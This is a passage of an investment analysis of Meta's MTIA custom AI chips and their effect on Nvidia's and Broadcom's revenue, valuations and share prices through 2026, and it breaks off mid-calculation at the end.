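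Huang had another argument from scarce power. With the wrong chip design, he said, "even if it's free, it's not cheap enough", because the owner still has to pay about $40 billion for a gigawatt data centre with nothing in it. His reasoning amounts to this:

cost per token = (cost of building + cost of chips) ÷ tokens produced

If the building costs $40 billion and Nvidia's equipment costs another $40 billion, Nvidia's cost per token would be lower than that of a rival's free chips only if its equipment produced more than twice as many tokens. Huang said the building's cost was spread over 15 years. If the chips last five years, only a third of that cost, about $13 billion, applies to one set of chips. Nvidia's equipment would then need to produce more than four times as many tokens to have the lower cost per token.

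MTIA isn't free, though, so Nvidia needs a smaller advantage. If a gigawatt of MTIA cost Meta $20 billion, Nvidia would need to produce about 1.3 times as many tokens per gigawatt if the full building cost is counted, or 1.6 times if only a third is. The theoretical limits for single chips put Rubin between 4% and 67% ahead of the MTIA 450, depending on the requests. These per-chip limits can't show whether Nvidia has the advantage it needs per gigawatt, but they don't suggest that Meta's design is hopeless. The 35-fold gain in tokens per watt that Huang reported doesn't show this either, because it was over Hopper, an older Nvidia generation.

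### One gigawatt moved from Nvidia to MTIA

The common estimate that Nvidia earns about $35 billion from each gigawatt of AI data centre comes from Huang, who gave that figure in August 2025 and put the total cost of a gigawatt at $50 billion to $60 billion. A year later Nvidia gave separate figures for each generation: $18 billion for Hopper, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Rubin. Huang's figure is too high for Blackwell, the generation on sale when he spoke, and slightly low for Rubin. Since Meta plans to install the MTIA 450 in 2027, the Rubin figure is the better estimate of what Nvidia would lose per gigawatt.

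The table compares each estimate with two measures of Nvidia's annual revenue. The first is $312 billion, which annualizes the $78 billion forecast for the quarter under way in March 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *What AI bubble?*). The second is about $680 billion, which would be Nvidia's fiscal 2028 revenue if fiscal 2027 comes to about $400 billion and revenue then grows 70%, as the company forecast in August.

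| Nvidia's revenue from one gigawatt | Share of $312 billion (pace in March 2026) | Share of $680 billion (fiscal 2028) |
|---|---|---|
| $25 billion (Blackwell) | 8% | 4% |
| $35 billion (Huang, August 2025) | 11% | 5% |
| $40 billion (Rubin) | 13% | 6% |

If Meta installed two gigawatts of MTIA chips in 2027 instead of Rubin, Nvidia would miss out on $80 billion, or 12% of its expected revenue for fiscal 2028. That would be a serious loss from a single customer, but smaller than the growth of about $280 billion that Nvidia expects that year.

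The effect on Nvidia's value depends mostly on whether it loses the sales once or every year. At a gross margin of 75% and a tax rate of 16%, $35 billion of sales produces about $22 billion in after-tax profit if Nvidia's other costs stay the same. Losing that profit once would reduce the value of a $4.5 trillion company by 0.5%. If Meta replaced a gigawatt of Nvidia's chips with MTIA every year, and investors valued each dollar of annual profit at $25, Nvidia's value would fall by about $550 billion, or 12%.

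Nvidia's shares did not fall like that on 11 March, so investors that day did not conclude that Nvidia was about to lose a gigawatt of sales every year.

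## What March commentary said about Broadcom

Broadcom earns revenue from every MTIA chip that Meta installs, so its shareholders had less to fear from the announcement than Nvidia's. A week later, in MarketBeat's *Why Meta's AI Chip Announcement Has Broadcom Investors Paying Attention*, Leo Miller welcomed that Meta and Broadcom had now named each other as partners and that MTIA was expanding from recommendation into generative AI. But he also noted that Meta had not announced a chip for training generative models, which delayed a possible source of revenue for Broadcom.

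### How new the confirmation was

According to Miller, Broadcom had never referred to Meta as a custom-chip customer on an earnings call before 4 March, when Hock Tan called MTIA "alive and well". Tan's earlier remarks fit this. He spoke of "our three hyperscale customers" in December 2024 (AllMind, *AVGO Q4 2024 Earnings Call*) and "our three customers" in September 2025 (AllMind, *Q3 2025 Broadcom Inc Earnings Call*). On 11 December 2025 he named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI but still referred to "our other two customers" (AlphaStreet, *Broadcom Inc (AVGO) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025).

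That December call came 17 days after the report that Meta might buy Google's TPUs. Tan said the two unnamed customers were not using TPUs and preferred to "control their own destiny" with their own chips. Investors who assumed one of them was Meta would have heard this as a defense of MTIA, three months before Tan mentioned it by name.

Most investors probably did assume that Meta was a Broadcom customer. In May 2022, JPMorgan analyst Harlan Sur predicted that Meta would become Broadcom's next $1 billion-a-year custom-chip customer within three to four years, according to Euronews (2022). By March 2025, Fortune (2025) described Google and Meta as customers for Broadcom's custom chips without treating it as news. Miller wrote that markets "already generally accepted this partnership".

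Meta's filings also show how much it pays Broadcom, which it has to disclose because Tan sits on its board. Meta paid about $987 million in 2024 for components and for engineering and design services, according to Fintool's *Hock Tan*. It paid about $2.3 billion in 2025, but investors learned this only in April 2026, from Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026).

These sums cover everything Meta buys from Broadcom, so MTIA accounts for only part of them. Even the full $2.3 billion is less than 12% of the $20 billion of AI revenue that Broadcom reported for fiscal 2025. Broadcom's revenue from Meta would have to grow almost ninefold in two years to reach $20 billion in 2027, the rough estimate based on Tan's gigawatt figures. Shareholders already knew Meta was the customer and needed to know how many chips it would buy, but Meta gave no volumes on 11 March.

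### More work for MTIA, but no new training chip

Miller reasoned that if Broadcom supports both Meta's established services and its new ones, it should sell more chips. Meta wrote in a shorter version of its announcement that the MTIA 400, 450 and 500 could handle all its workloads, and that it would use them mainly for generative AI inference into 2027. If Meta previously ran that inference on GPUs, Broadcom had earned little from it, so most of the revenue would be new.

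Miller cited a forecast by the consulting firm McKinsey that inference would grow 35% a year for five years, or about 4.5-fold, and make up more than half of AI computing by 2030. Deloitte expected inference to reach two thirds of AI computing in 2026. The two firms must be counting different things or disagree badly, so their forecasts support the direction of Miller's argument but not any particular revenue figure. Meta also said it would keep buying chips from several suppliers, so it was unclear how much of the growth would go to MTIA.

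On training, Miller relied on remarks that Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, made at the Morgan Stanley conference on 4 March. Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Develop Custom Chips to Train Its AI Models* (2026) quotes her as saying, "Some of our workloads really are very customized to us." Meta had started with ranking and recommendation workloads, where it had installed most of its custom chips. Li said Meta expected and hoped to extend their use over time, eventually to training AI models, according to GMT8 Press' *Meta plans to develop its own chips to train its in-house AI models* (2026).

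Bloomberg's headline presented this as a plan, but Miller interpreted it as a delay. Miller's reading seems closer to what Li said, since she gave no date beyond "eventually", and a finance chief with a schedule would probably have given at least a year. By Li's reasoning, a custom chip is also hard to justify for training. Meta's recommendation models are unusual, but it trains large language models much as other AI companies do, and Nvidia already designs GPUs for that job.

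Meta had reportedly scrapped its Olympus training chip. Miller called the chip's absence a negative for Broadcom, which he presumed was helping to develop it. The damage to the 2027 forecast was probably small, because Tan promised multiple gigawatts several days after the Olympus report and is unlikely to have counted on a chip that Meta had just dropped. Shareholders lost a possible addition to revenue in later years.

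### Two chips a year

Miller also thought the title of Meta's post, "Four MTIA Chips in Two Years", supported Tan's statement on the March call that most customers were moving to two custom chips a year. Miller called this "the exact pace" Meta described. Both work out to two chips a year, but Tan was describing a different kind of programme.

Tan had explained the idea in December, when Christopher Muse of the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald asked whether existing customers might each order several kinds of chip. He replied that each customer could now have one XPU for training and another for inference, in "almost two parallel threads", as AlphaStreet recorded. Meta's four chips, however, form a single line. Meta wrote that the MTIA 300 "evolved into" the MTIA 400, which it then developed into the 450 and the 500, both of which are inference chips.

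Broadcom earns more revenue from two chips that serve different purposes than from two chips when one replaces the other. Suppose a customer installs one gigawatt of training chips and one gigawatt of inference chips every year. If Broadcom supplies a chip for each purpose, it sells two gigawatts. If it supplies only inference chips and replaces the design every six months, it sells half a gigawatt of each design. At $10 billion per gigawatt, its annual revenue is $20 billion in the first case and $10 billion in the second, although it develops two chips a year in both.

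Tan's December answer partly supports Miller. Tan said customers also wanted different amounts of memory and bandwidth for different parts of inference, such as prefill and decode. Meta could split its line that way later, but in March it announced no separate chips for prefill and decode. It also reused chiplets and racks to reduce the work needed for each new chip, so Broadcom's design fees may not rise in proportion to the number of designs.

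### Customer-owned tooling

Broadcom's customers might also move to customer-owned tooling, doing the design work themselves and paying a partner only for manufacturing. Broadcom would then lose much of its revenue from each chip, though it could still sell network switches to those customers.

Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked about this in December. Tan called it "an overblown hypothesis" and said he did not think it would happen, according to VectorShift. He argued that a company building language models has to choose where to use its engineers, while chip technology keeps changing and GPU makers keep improving their products. He made much the same case in March.

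His argument holds for companies with small chip teams, but it is less reassuring about Meta, which has worked on its own chips since at least 2020. Tan had also conceded in March 2025 that "we are not really the creator of those XPUs" because customers create them with Broadcom's help, according to AllMind's *AVGO Q1 2025 Earnings Call*. Broadcom also warned investors in its annual report, published in the same month as Tan's "overblown" remark, that some customers could become competitors.

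Meta's modular design could make it easier to move away from Broadcom gradually. For example, Meta could take over the compute chiplet and leave the network chiplets to Broadcom. But the six-month schedule for new chips makes any change of partner risky, because several generations are in development at once and a mistake could delay all of them.

Customer-owned tooling was a reason to doubt Broadcom's revenue from about 2028, but not the forecast for 2027. Tan said in March 2025 that a customer's first chip typically takes a year and a half with Broadcom's help, and called that very fast. If Meta had begun a chip without Broadcom in March 2026, it probably would not have had one before late 2027. Meta also committed in April 2026 to more than one gigawatt of chips developed with Broadcom (Meta, 2026).

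### Lower margins on complete racks

Broadcom had started selling some customers whole racks, which contain many parts it buys from other companies. Passing those parts on at cost lowers its gross margin, as more expensive memory does at Nvidia. For example, if Broadcom sells chips for $100 that cost $32 to make, its gross margin is 68%, which is what its chip business earned in the quarter to November 2025. If it adds $50 of other companies' parts and charges $150, its gross profit is still $68, but its margin falls to 45%.

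Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein asked in December whether Broadcom's overall gross margin, then 77.9%, could fall into the sixties. Kirsten Spears, the finance chief, gave no figure but said that gross profit would rise in dollars and fall as a percentage of sales once rack shipments grew in the second half of 2026. Tan added that operating costs would grow more slowly than sales, which would soften the effect on operating profit. MarketBeat reported that in March Broadcom reversed its earlier statements that gross margin would deteriorate. This was welcome, but Broadcom had changed its margin outlook within three months and could change it again.

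Meta was not the main source of this risk, because the racks Tan discussed in December were for Anthropic and his $100 billion forecast for 2027 counted only chips. A milder version of the problem applies to MTIA, since Spears said Broadcom also passes on the cost of the memory in its XPUs. The MTIA 500 has between a third and 78% more HBM than the 450. The extra memory could raise Broadcom's revenue per chip considerably but add little profit, so even an accurate estimate of Broadcom's content per gigawatt at Meta would make the business look more profitable than it is.

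### Six customers

Broadcom expected more than $100 billion of AI revenue in 2027, most of it from six XPU customers. Tan's customer-by-customer account in March made the forecast more believable, but Broadcom remained just as dependent on each customer. At the average of $10 billion per gigawatt, if one customer postponed one gigawatt, Broadcom would lose about a tenth of the forecast revenue.

The number of customers had doubled in a year to six. In March 2025 Tan counted three, leaving out companies that had not yet deployed their chips at scale. Two of the six are linked, because Anthropic uses Google's TPUs and a serious fault in one TPU generation could affect both companies' orders. Anthropic accounted for $21 billion (29%) of the $73 billion of AI orders Broadcom held in December.

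A larger MTIA programme would make Broadcom less reliant on Google and Anthropic, since Meta's chips are a separate design and Meta pays for them out of a profitable advertising business. But if Meta accounted for a fifth of the 2027 gigawatts, a cancellation by Meta would hurt Broadcom far more than it would have in 2025.

### What Broadcom's share price already assumed

Long before March, investors could have estimated what Meta might be worth to Broadcom. In December 2024 Tan said Broadcom's three hyperscale customers would represent a market of $60 billion to $90 billion for the company in fiscal 2027, or $20 billion to $30 billion each if split equally. He expected each customer to plan a cluster of a million XPUs. A million MTIA 450s would need about 2.1 gigawatts, if a third of the power goes to cooling, servers and networking.

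If Meta was one of the three, Tan's "multiple gigawatts" in March 2026 was close to what he had implied 15 months earlier. The earlier figure was the size of the market open to Broadcom, not a sales forecast. The Olympus report had since given investors reason to doubt that figure, so Tan's March remarks mostly restored an old expectation.

Broadcom's high valuation also left little room for good news to lift the shares. They closed at $341.57 on 11 March, about 67 times the previous year's earnings of $5.12 per share. The earnings figure comes from dividing a May share price of $414.14 by the price-to-earnings ratio of 80.89 that MarketBeat listed at that price, before Broadcom's next results. With about 4.97 billion shares, including those promised to employees, the company was worth about $1.7 trillion.

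A rough calculation shows what investors had to believe to pay that much. It uses Tan's $100 billion for AI chips and assumes that Broadcom's other businesses do not grow. It also assumes a 50% operating margin for chips, below the 59% Broadcom earned in late 2025, because AI chips contain so much memory bought from other companies. The other figures come from Broadcom's December call, and the profits are before interest.

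| | Annual revenue | Operating margin | Profit after 16.5% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2027 forecast | $100 billion | 50% | $41.8 billion |
| Other chips | $16.4 billion | 50% | $6.8 billion |
| Software | $27 billion | 78% | $17.6 billion |
| Total | $143.4 billion | | $66.2 billion |

At 25 times annual profit, the multiple used earlier for Nvidia, Broadcom would be worth about $1.65 trillion, slightly less than its actual value on 11 March. A higher multiple would leave some room for the shares to rise, but on these numbers investors were already paying for most of the $100 billion, including Meta's part of it.

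The same method gives a rough estimate of how much the confirmation could have added. If Meta brought in $20 billion a year, Broadcom would earn about $8.4 billion from it after tax, worth roughly $209 billion, or 12% of the company. If investors had been 80% sure of this business and Meta's announcement made them 90% sure, Broadcom's value should have risen by a tenth of that $209 billion, or 1.2% of the company. The announcement would have had to raise their confidence by about 33 percentage points to produce a 4% move, which is large enough to distinguish from ordinary trading.

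Such a large change was unlikely a week after Tan's call, especially since the missing training chip had the opposite effect. The 0.3% fall in Broadcom's shares on 11 March is therefore consistent with investors accepting everything Miller wrote in the company's favour.

### Micron, Credo, Monolithic Power and Arista

March commentary also named four smaller suppliers as winners: Micron for memory, Credo and Arista for networking, and Monolithic Power for the chips that convert electricity to the voltage a processor needs. Meta named none of them in its technical post. If MTIA only replaces GPUs Meta would otherwise have bought, a supplier gains only if Meta buys more from it for MTIA systems than it would have for Nvidia systems.

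Micron has a reasonable case on that test, because a gigawatt of MTIA 450s uses about a third more HBM than a gigawatt of Rubin GPUs. Meta probably also needs HBM4, the newest kind. If the MTIA 450 has eight stacks, each must supply 2.3 terabytes per second. Naji, the William Blair analyst who compared MTIA with Rubin, puts an HBM4 stack at more than 2 terabytes per second and a previous-generation stack at 1.2 to 1.3. But SK Hynix and Samsung also make HBM, so Micron benefits directly only if it wins the order. While memory is scarce, Micron could sell the same chips to another buyer anyway.

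The argument for Monolithic Power is weaker than it looks from the chip specifications. Power per chip more than doubles from the MTIA 300 to the MTIA 500, so each chip needs more power conversion. But a gigawatt of capacity runs fewer of the higher-power chips, so the total power is the same. The company gains if Meta builds more data centres, whether it fills them with MTIA chips or GPUs.

Arista, which makes network switches, developed its 7700 switch with Meta, according to Fintool. Arista presented the 7700 as a product for clusters of up to 10,000 GPUs, so the company was already selling to data centres like Meta's before the new chips arrived. MTIA might add to those sales, but it could also shift some of them to Broadcom's switches.

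Credo sells copper cables with built-in chips that carry data up to seven metres. William Blair's *Credo Technology Group Holding Ltd Initiation* forecast revenue of $1.38 billion for Credo's fiscal 2027. A $100 million order from Meta would be about 7% of that and 0.1% of Broadcom's $100 billion, so any new business from MTIA would be much more likely to affect Credo's shares than Broadcom's.

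## April to June 2026: the Meta contract and Broadcom's June share fall

Hock Tan's March promise of "multiple gigawatts" for Meta became a contract on 14 April, and Broadcom's shares rose 4% the next day. A delivery schedule followed on 3 June, with most of Meta's chips due in 2028. The shares fell almost 13% the next day, but analysts mostly blamed other parts of Broadcom's outlook.

### The agreement of 14 April

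After the market closed on 14 April, Meta and Broadcom announced that they would develop several more generations of MTIA together. Meta committed to more than one gigawatt and called this the first phase of a "multi-gigawatt rollout". The deal runs through 2029, according to The Next Web's *Meta and Broadcom extend their AI chip deal to 2029* (2026). Meta gave no price, but Bloomberg's *Meta, Broadcom Deepen Ties on Chips; Tan Departs Meta Board* (2026) cited a person familiar with the plans who expected the rollout to be worth billions of dollars. At $10 billion per gigawatt, the rough average from Tan's March figures, the first gigawatt would bring Broadcom more than four times the $2.3 billion Meta paid it in 2025.

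The commitment made this deal firmer than Meta's February agreement with Nvidia, whose announcement contained no obligation to buy. But only the first gigawatt of MTIA chips was firm, much less than the 6 gigawatts of GPUs that Meta might take from AMD. Mark Zuckerberg expected "multiple gigawatts over time" but gave no dates. Meta had also ordered custom processors from Arm and rented capacity from the cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta doubles down on partnership with Broadcom on custom AI processors* (2026).

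Broadcom also said the new chips would be the first custom AI chips made with a 2-nanometre process. The compute chiplet in the MTIA 300 uses an older 3-nanometre process. A newer process usually fits more circuits into the same area and uses less power per calculation, which helps a company short of power. It also carries more risk of early manufacturing problems, and Meta's plan to release a new chip every six months leaves little time to fix them. The agreement runs through 2029, so it must also cover chips later than the MTIA 500, and the 2-nanometre chip may not be one of the four Meta announced in March.

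### Tan's seat on Meta's board

Meta also announced that Tan would leave its board and advise it on custom chips, citing the scale of the partnership. Tan had told the company on 8 April that he would not stand for re-election, according to Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026). He stayed a director until the annual meeting on 27 May, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) AGM 2026 summary* (2026). He was therefore on Meta's board both when he defended MTIA in March and when the companies announced the contract.

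Tan's March remarks were hard to interpret because he had chips to sell and, as a Meta director, knew the company's plans but had to keep them confidential. Investors had good reason to trust what he actually said, because a false statement about a company on whose board he sat could have led to lawsuits. It is less clear why he didn't mention Olympus, the training chip that Meta had reportedly scrapped. The report may have been right, or he may not have been free to discuss the chip.

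Meta (2024) cited Tan's expertise in silicon when it appointed him. It paid Broadcom about $500 million in 2023, the year before he joined (Deka, 2024). By 2025 the payments were more than four times as large. A customer normally pays more as its chips move from design into production, so the increase doesn't show that Tan influenced the purchases. Meta's policy requires a board committee to review any such deal worth more than $120,000. In Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026), the board concluded that the business with Broadcom did not interfere with Tan's independent judgment. That conclusion would have been harder to defend once Meta was placing orders worth around $10 billion.

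Tan still has a conflict of interest as an adviser, because he will advise Meta on its chip plans, including how much of the design work it should take over itself, while his company sells it the chips. Investors may also lose useful information. With Tan off the board, Meta will probably stop disclosing its payments to Broadcom after reporting those for 2026, just before Broadcom delivers most of the new chips.

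### How the shares reacted in April

Broadcom's shares rose more than 3% in late trading on 14 April, and Meta's rose 0.5% (Stocktwits, *Why Did AVGO Stock Jump Over 3% In After-Hours Trading Today?*). The next day Broadcom opened 2.4% higher and closed at $396.72, up 4.19% (Stock Alarm). The late trading is the better guide to the contract's effect because the closing price also reflects everything else that happened on 15 April.

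A 3% rise in Broadcom's shares added about $57 billion to its market value, which was then about $1.9 trillion. A single gigawatt would bring in only about $4 billion of after-tax profit, assuming $10 billion of revenue and a 50% operating margin, so investors were paying for more than the first order. By the method applied to the March announcement, a lasting Meta business of $20 billion a year would be worth about $209 billion to Broadcom. The $57 billion gain is consistent with investors raising the probability they gave to that business by about 27 percentage points. That is a big change, but a signed commitment is much better evidence than a product announcement without volumes.

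Nvidia opened three cents above its previous close on 15 April and finished the day up 1.2% at $198.87. If investors had thought that every gigawatt of MTIA replaced a gigawatt of Nvidia's chips, the shares should have fallen sharply. Nvidia earns about $40 billion from a gigawatt of Rubin systems, roughly four times what Broadcom earns from an average gigawatt, and keeps more of it as profit. Even allowing for Nvidia's larger market value, full replacement would have cost its shareholders about 2.4% for every 1% that Broadcom's gained. A 3% rise in Broadcom would have meant a fall of about 7% in Nvidia, far more than its normal daily movement.

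Investors could still have expected Nvidia to lose a small part of Meta's business. If MTIA replaced Nvidia's chips in one gigawatt out of five, the implied fall in Nvidia's shares would be about 1.4%, which ordinary daily price changes could hide. The 1.2% gain doesn't show that the contract helped Nvidia either. Stock Alarm lists it as the eleventh daily rise in a row, so something broader was lifting the shares.

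The shares had moved similarly a week earlier, after another custom-chip deal. On 6 April Broadcom announced that it would make Google's TPUs through 2031, and Anthropic announced its agreement for 3.5 gigawatts of them. Broadcom rose 6.2% the next day and Nvidia 0.3%.

### The June schedule for Meta

On 3 June, a week after leaving Meta's board, Tan told investors that Broadcom expected to deploy 3 gigawatts of MTIA capacity for Meta through the end of 2028, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Broadcom had received an order for the first gigawatt, covering accelerators and networking, and would start delivering it in the second half of 2027.

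Tan's March phrase, "multiple gigawatts in 2027 and beyond", was vague enough to fit this schedule, but Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon had taken it to mean at least two gigawatts for Meta in 2027. Under the new schedule, Broadcom would deliver at most the first gigawatt that year. If that delivery takes 12 months, only about half would arrive before 2028.

The table shows how this affects Broadcom's revenue from Meta at three levels of content per gigawatt. The 2028 rows assume Broadcom delivers the full 3 gigawatts by the end of that year.

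| | Gigawatts | At $10 billion per gigawatt | At $15 billion | At $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, Rasgon's count in March | 2 | $20 billion | $30 billion | $40 billion |
| 2027, whole first order delivered | 1 | $10 billion | $15 billion | $20 billion |
| 2027, half of first order delivered | 0.5 | $5 billion | $7.5 billion | $10 billion |
| 2028, after 1 gigawatt in 2027 | 2 | $20 billion | $30 billion | $40 billion |
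| 2028, after 0.5 gigawatts in 2027 | 2.5 | $25 billion | $37.5 billion | $50 billion |

At the average rate, the estimate for 2027 falls from $20 billion to between $5 billion and $10 billion, and most of the revenue moves to 2028. The drop is probably larger in Broadcom's accounts, because its fiscal 2027 ends on 31 October. If deliveries begin in July 2027 and run evenly for a year, only a third of the first gigawatt, or about $3.3 billion, counts towards Broadcom's forecast of more than $100 billion for that fiscal year.

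These figures may leave out some MTIA sales. Tan said in March that Broadcom was already shipping chips to Meta, and Meta planned to deploy the MTIA 450 in early 2027, before deliveries under the new order begin. Either Broadcom will supply the MTIA 450 under earlier orders, which would add to its 2027 revenue, or the chip has been delayed.

Which column applies is also uncertain. On the June call, Joshua Buchalter of the investment bank TD Cowen noted that Broadcom had previously talked of $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, which would put revenue from ten gigawatts far above $100 billion. Tan replied that content per gigawatt would rise with each chip generation. Earlier on the call, he had described it as "relatively stable", because more expensive chips also draw more power, so fewer fit in a gigawatt. He also suggested that AI revenue in 2027 would be about double the $56 billion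 forecast for 2026. That would be $112 billion, or about $11 billion for each of the ten gigawatts, so the first column is probably the closest for 2027. For 2028, when Meta would be receiving newer chips, $15 billion is more plausible.

Rasgon asked whether the customer targets implied more or fewer gigawatts for 2027 than in March, and Tan answered that Broadcom still planned to ship 10 and that "nothing has changed". If the March total had included two gigawatts for Meta, other customers must have added at least one to keep the total at 10. OpenAI was now due to install 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, more than Meta. But Tan had never confirmed Rasgon's count, and his plan for Meta may have been lower all along.

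### Why Broadcom fell on 4 June

Broadcom's AI revenue for the quarter to early May was $10.8 billion, 143% more than a year earlier. Its shares still opened about 14% lower on 4 June, according to FXStreet's *Broadcom plunge drags down NASDAQ, but Dow Jones surges on lower Oil*. Star-Telegram's *Broadcom CEO unnerves AI backers* reported that they closed at $418.91, down 12.59%. The fall erased about $285 billion of market value.

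In March, Broadcom had forecast $10.7 billion in AI revenue, so investors already knew it would more than double. They were trading on the outlook, and its AI forecast was disappointing. *Broadcom Boasts Record Q2, But It Wasn't Good Enough For Wall Street* (2026) gives the analysts' forecasts for AI revenue below, and FXStreet gives the one for total revenue.

| | Broadcom's forecast | Analysts' forecast | Difference |
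|---|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue | $29.4 billion | $28.5 billion | +3.2% |
| Third-quarter AI revenue | $16.0 billion | $17.2 billion | −7.0% |
| Fiscal 2026 AI revenue | $56 billion | $57.5 billion | −2.6% |

In March, Broadcom's chip forecast had beaten expectations by 13%. In June, its forecast for total revenue was higher than expected even though its AI forecast fell short. An expected jump in software sales from $7.2 billion to $8.9 billion in one quarter helped make up the difference, but investors had bid up the shares because of AI.

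The 2027 outlook mattered more because the share price had risen so far. Broadcom closed at about $479 on 3 June, 40% above its 11 March price, although the company had not since raised its forecast of 10 gigawatts and more than $100 billion. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Broadcom set to shed US$300 billion in value* (2026), the shares had risen 15% in the two weeks before the fall, and the company was worth $2.268 trillion before it.

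The profit calculation applied to Broadcom's March share price suggests what investors were now assuming. At 25 times annual profit, and with the same assumptions about margins and other businesses, a value of $2.268 trillion requires about $160 billion of AI revenue. Over 10 gigawatts, that is $16 billion per gigawatt, within the range Buchalter mentioned. Tan again promised only "in excess of" $100 billion. The closing price on 4 June still implied about $130 billion, so investors had lowered their expectations but still expected more than Tan's minimum.

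Matt Britzman, an analyst at the investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown, told BNN Bloomberg that the market "wanted perfection". BNN Bloomberg reported that Tan had slightly raised the 2027 total to "more than 10" gigawatts, but Tan's answer to Rasgon contradicts this.

### What analysts said about Meta

Analysts hardly mentioned Meta when they explained the fall. Cody Acree of the brokerage Benchmark blamed the two AI forecasts that missed expectations, a lower gross margin and the unchanged outlook for 2027. *Competitive Risk Starting To Materialize At Broadcom*, from the investment newsletter Beyond The Hype (2026), included Meta's delivery schedule among the call's highlights. In its view, one of the bigger reasons for the fall was that investors had expected strong demand from Google to raise the 2027 forecast.

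Investors also worried that Google would give some of its chip work to other suppliers. Tan said on the call that Broadcom expected "some diversity of sources" for Google's chips. John Vinh of KeyBanc, another investment bank, warned that Broadcom could lose some of that work to chips developed with MediaTek, according to the Star-Telegram. Permanently losing part of the orders from Google, its largest AI customer, would hurt Broadcom far more than receiving Meta's orders a year late.

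A rough calculation supports the analysts' lack of interest in Meta. Delaying the whole $209 billion Meta business by one year would cost Broadcom about $19 billion at a 10% discount rate, or 0.8% of its value on 3 June. The shares fell by 15 times as much. The new dates could have hurt the shares more if investors had seen them as a sign of deeper trouble with MTIA, but Broadcom now had a purchase order, which it had not reported in March.

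Meta contributed indirectly to the fall in Broadcom's shares. Rasgon said that Broadcom's 2027 shipments seemed concentrated late in the year, and Tan agreed. This is partly because Meta's first deliveries are due in the second half. If Broadcom had been due to deliver two gigawatts to Meta in 2027, with its other customers' plans unchanged, the total would probably have exceeded 10 gigawatts, and Tan could have given investors the increase they wanted.

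Star-Telegram instead emphasised Tan's statement that Broadcom would sell only chips, not whole racks, and argued that the company was giving up a higher-margin business. This seems backwards, since Broadcom had said in December that rack sales would lower its gross margin. Kirsten Spears, then the finance chief, attributed the expected fall in gross margin from 77% to 74% to AI chip sales growing faster than software sales.

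Most analysts stayed positive, and at least 22 raised their price targets, according to BNN Bloomberg. Stocktwits' *AVGO Stock Extends Post-Earnings Selloff* reported that Morningstar called the $100 billion target a "sandbag" (deliberately low) and expected Broadcom to earn "well above $10 billion per gigawatt". Rasgon thought the shares might pause for a couple of quarters, but that the story would get interesting again in 2027.

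### Nvidia on 4 and 5 June

Nvidia rose 1.9% to about $218.66 on the day Broadcom fell 12.6%, while technology shares lost 1.2%, according to QuantBrainAI's *Daily Market Roundup* (2026). Some investors may have moved money from Broadcom to Nvidia, which Vinh named as his preferred chip stock. A slower MTIA rollout would also leave Nvidia room to sell more chips to Meta in early 2027. But the gain is about one standard deviation of Nvidia's daily abnormal return, so it is weak evidence for either explanation.

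The next day, Nvidia fell 6.2% to close at $205.10, according to Baselight (2026), and Broadcom fell another 7.9%, according to Reuters. Axios' *Chips sector bloodbath drags Nasdaq down 4.2%* (2026) explained that a strong jobs report had pushed up bond yields, which would make borrowing for AI projects more expensive. The main chip index fell 10.3%, its worst day since March 2020, and the S&P 500 fell 2.6%. Given Nvidia's beta of 2.28, estimated before the March announcement, the market's fall alone would have taken Nvidia down nearly 6%.

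Broadcom closed at $372.10 on 10 June, according to YCharts' *Broadcom Inc. (AVGO)* (2026), about 2% below its price just before the Meta contract. Nvidia's close on 5 June was still 4% above its 14 April price.

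## July to December 2026: chip production, cost savings and Nvidia's share of inference

Under Hock Tan's June schedule, most of Meta's chips would come in 2028, so only some of the claims that commentators had made in March could be tested during the rest of 2026. Meta's plans for its next three chips became clearer. Nvidia's and Broadcom's AI revenues more than doubled from a year earlier, yet both companies' shares were lower in late November than on the day Meta announced the chips.

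### Iris, Arke and Astrid

Meta planned to start manufacturing a chip code-named Iris in September, according to an internal memo that Paul, Cherney and Nellis described on 9 July in *Meta to put AI chip into production in September*. Bloomberg had reported in March that Iris is the MTIA 400, Arke the MTIA 450 and Astrid the MTIA 500. The September date therefore applied to Meta's general-purpose chip, not to Arke or Astrid, which are designed mainly for generative AI inference and are closer rivals to Nvidia's Rubin.

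Meta had tested Iris in only six weeks and found no major problems. This removed one common cause of delay, because a serious fault would have forced Meta to change the design and make new samples. According to the memo, adopting the latest GPUs "has been a heavy lift, and it has cost us time". Iris and its two successors use the same rack, which should make it easier to switch from one chip to the next.

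Whether production began on time is unconfirmed. On 2 September Tan said Broadcom expected production shipments of an MTIA accelerator in the quarter ending 1 November, according to Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the call. He did not say which one, but the MTIA 300 was already in production, so he probably meant the MTIA 400. An advanced chip usually spends months in the factory, so if TSMC started in September, few chips could have shipped by 1 November. Broadcom will report that quarter's results on 9 December, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Shares Close at $327.08 Ahead of Dec. 9 Results* (2026).

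Duprey (2026) writes in *Meta Can Save $8.5 Billion in 2027* that Arke is due in the first half of 2027 and Astrid later that year. In March, Meta had said "early 2027" for Arke, so the newer wording leaves room for a delay of a few months. Tan said Broadcom would deliver three generations of MTIA by the end of 2027, which fits Iris, Arke and Astrid. He also said Meta's 3 gigawatts through 2028 would be spread across all three. In June it was unclear whether that total included chips delivered before Meta's one-gigawatt order, but Tan's September wording suggests it does.

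The memo's figure of 14 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2027 covers every supplier's chips, not just MTIA. Meta expected to add 3.5 gigawatts in 2026, for a total of 7, and another 7 in 2027. Even if Broadcom delivered all of Meta's first one-gigawatt order in 2027, Meta would need other companies' chips for the remaining 6 gigawatts, about 70% more than its total planned addition in 2026. Some of that will go to AMD, but Nvidia could still sell Meta more chips in 2027 than in 2026, even if MTIA arrives on schedule.

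### Bank of America's $8.5 billion

Bank of America estimated that Meta could save about $8.5 billion in 2027 by using its own chips. As Duprey reported, the bank assumed that Meta would install 5 to 6 gigawatts of its own capacity for about $200 billion, that chips would make up 60% of the cost, and that custom chips would be about 40% cheaper than other companies' chips.

Duprey wrote that multiplying these assumptions together gives the $8.5 billion. It actually gives $48 billion:

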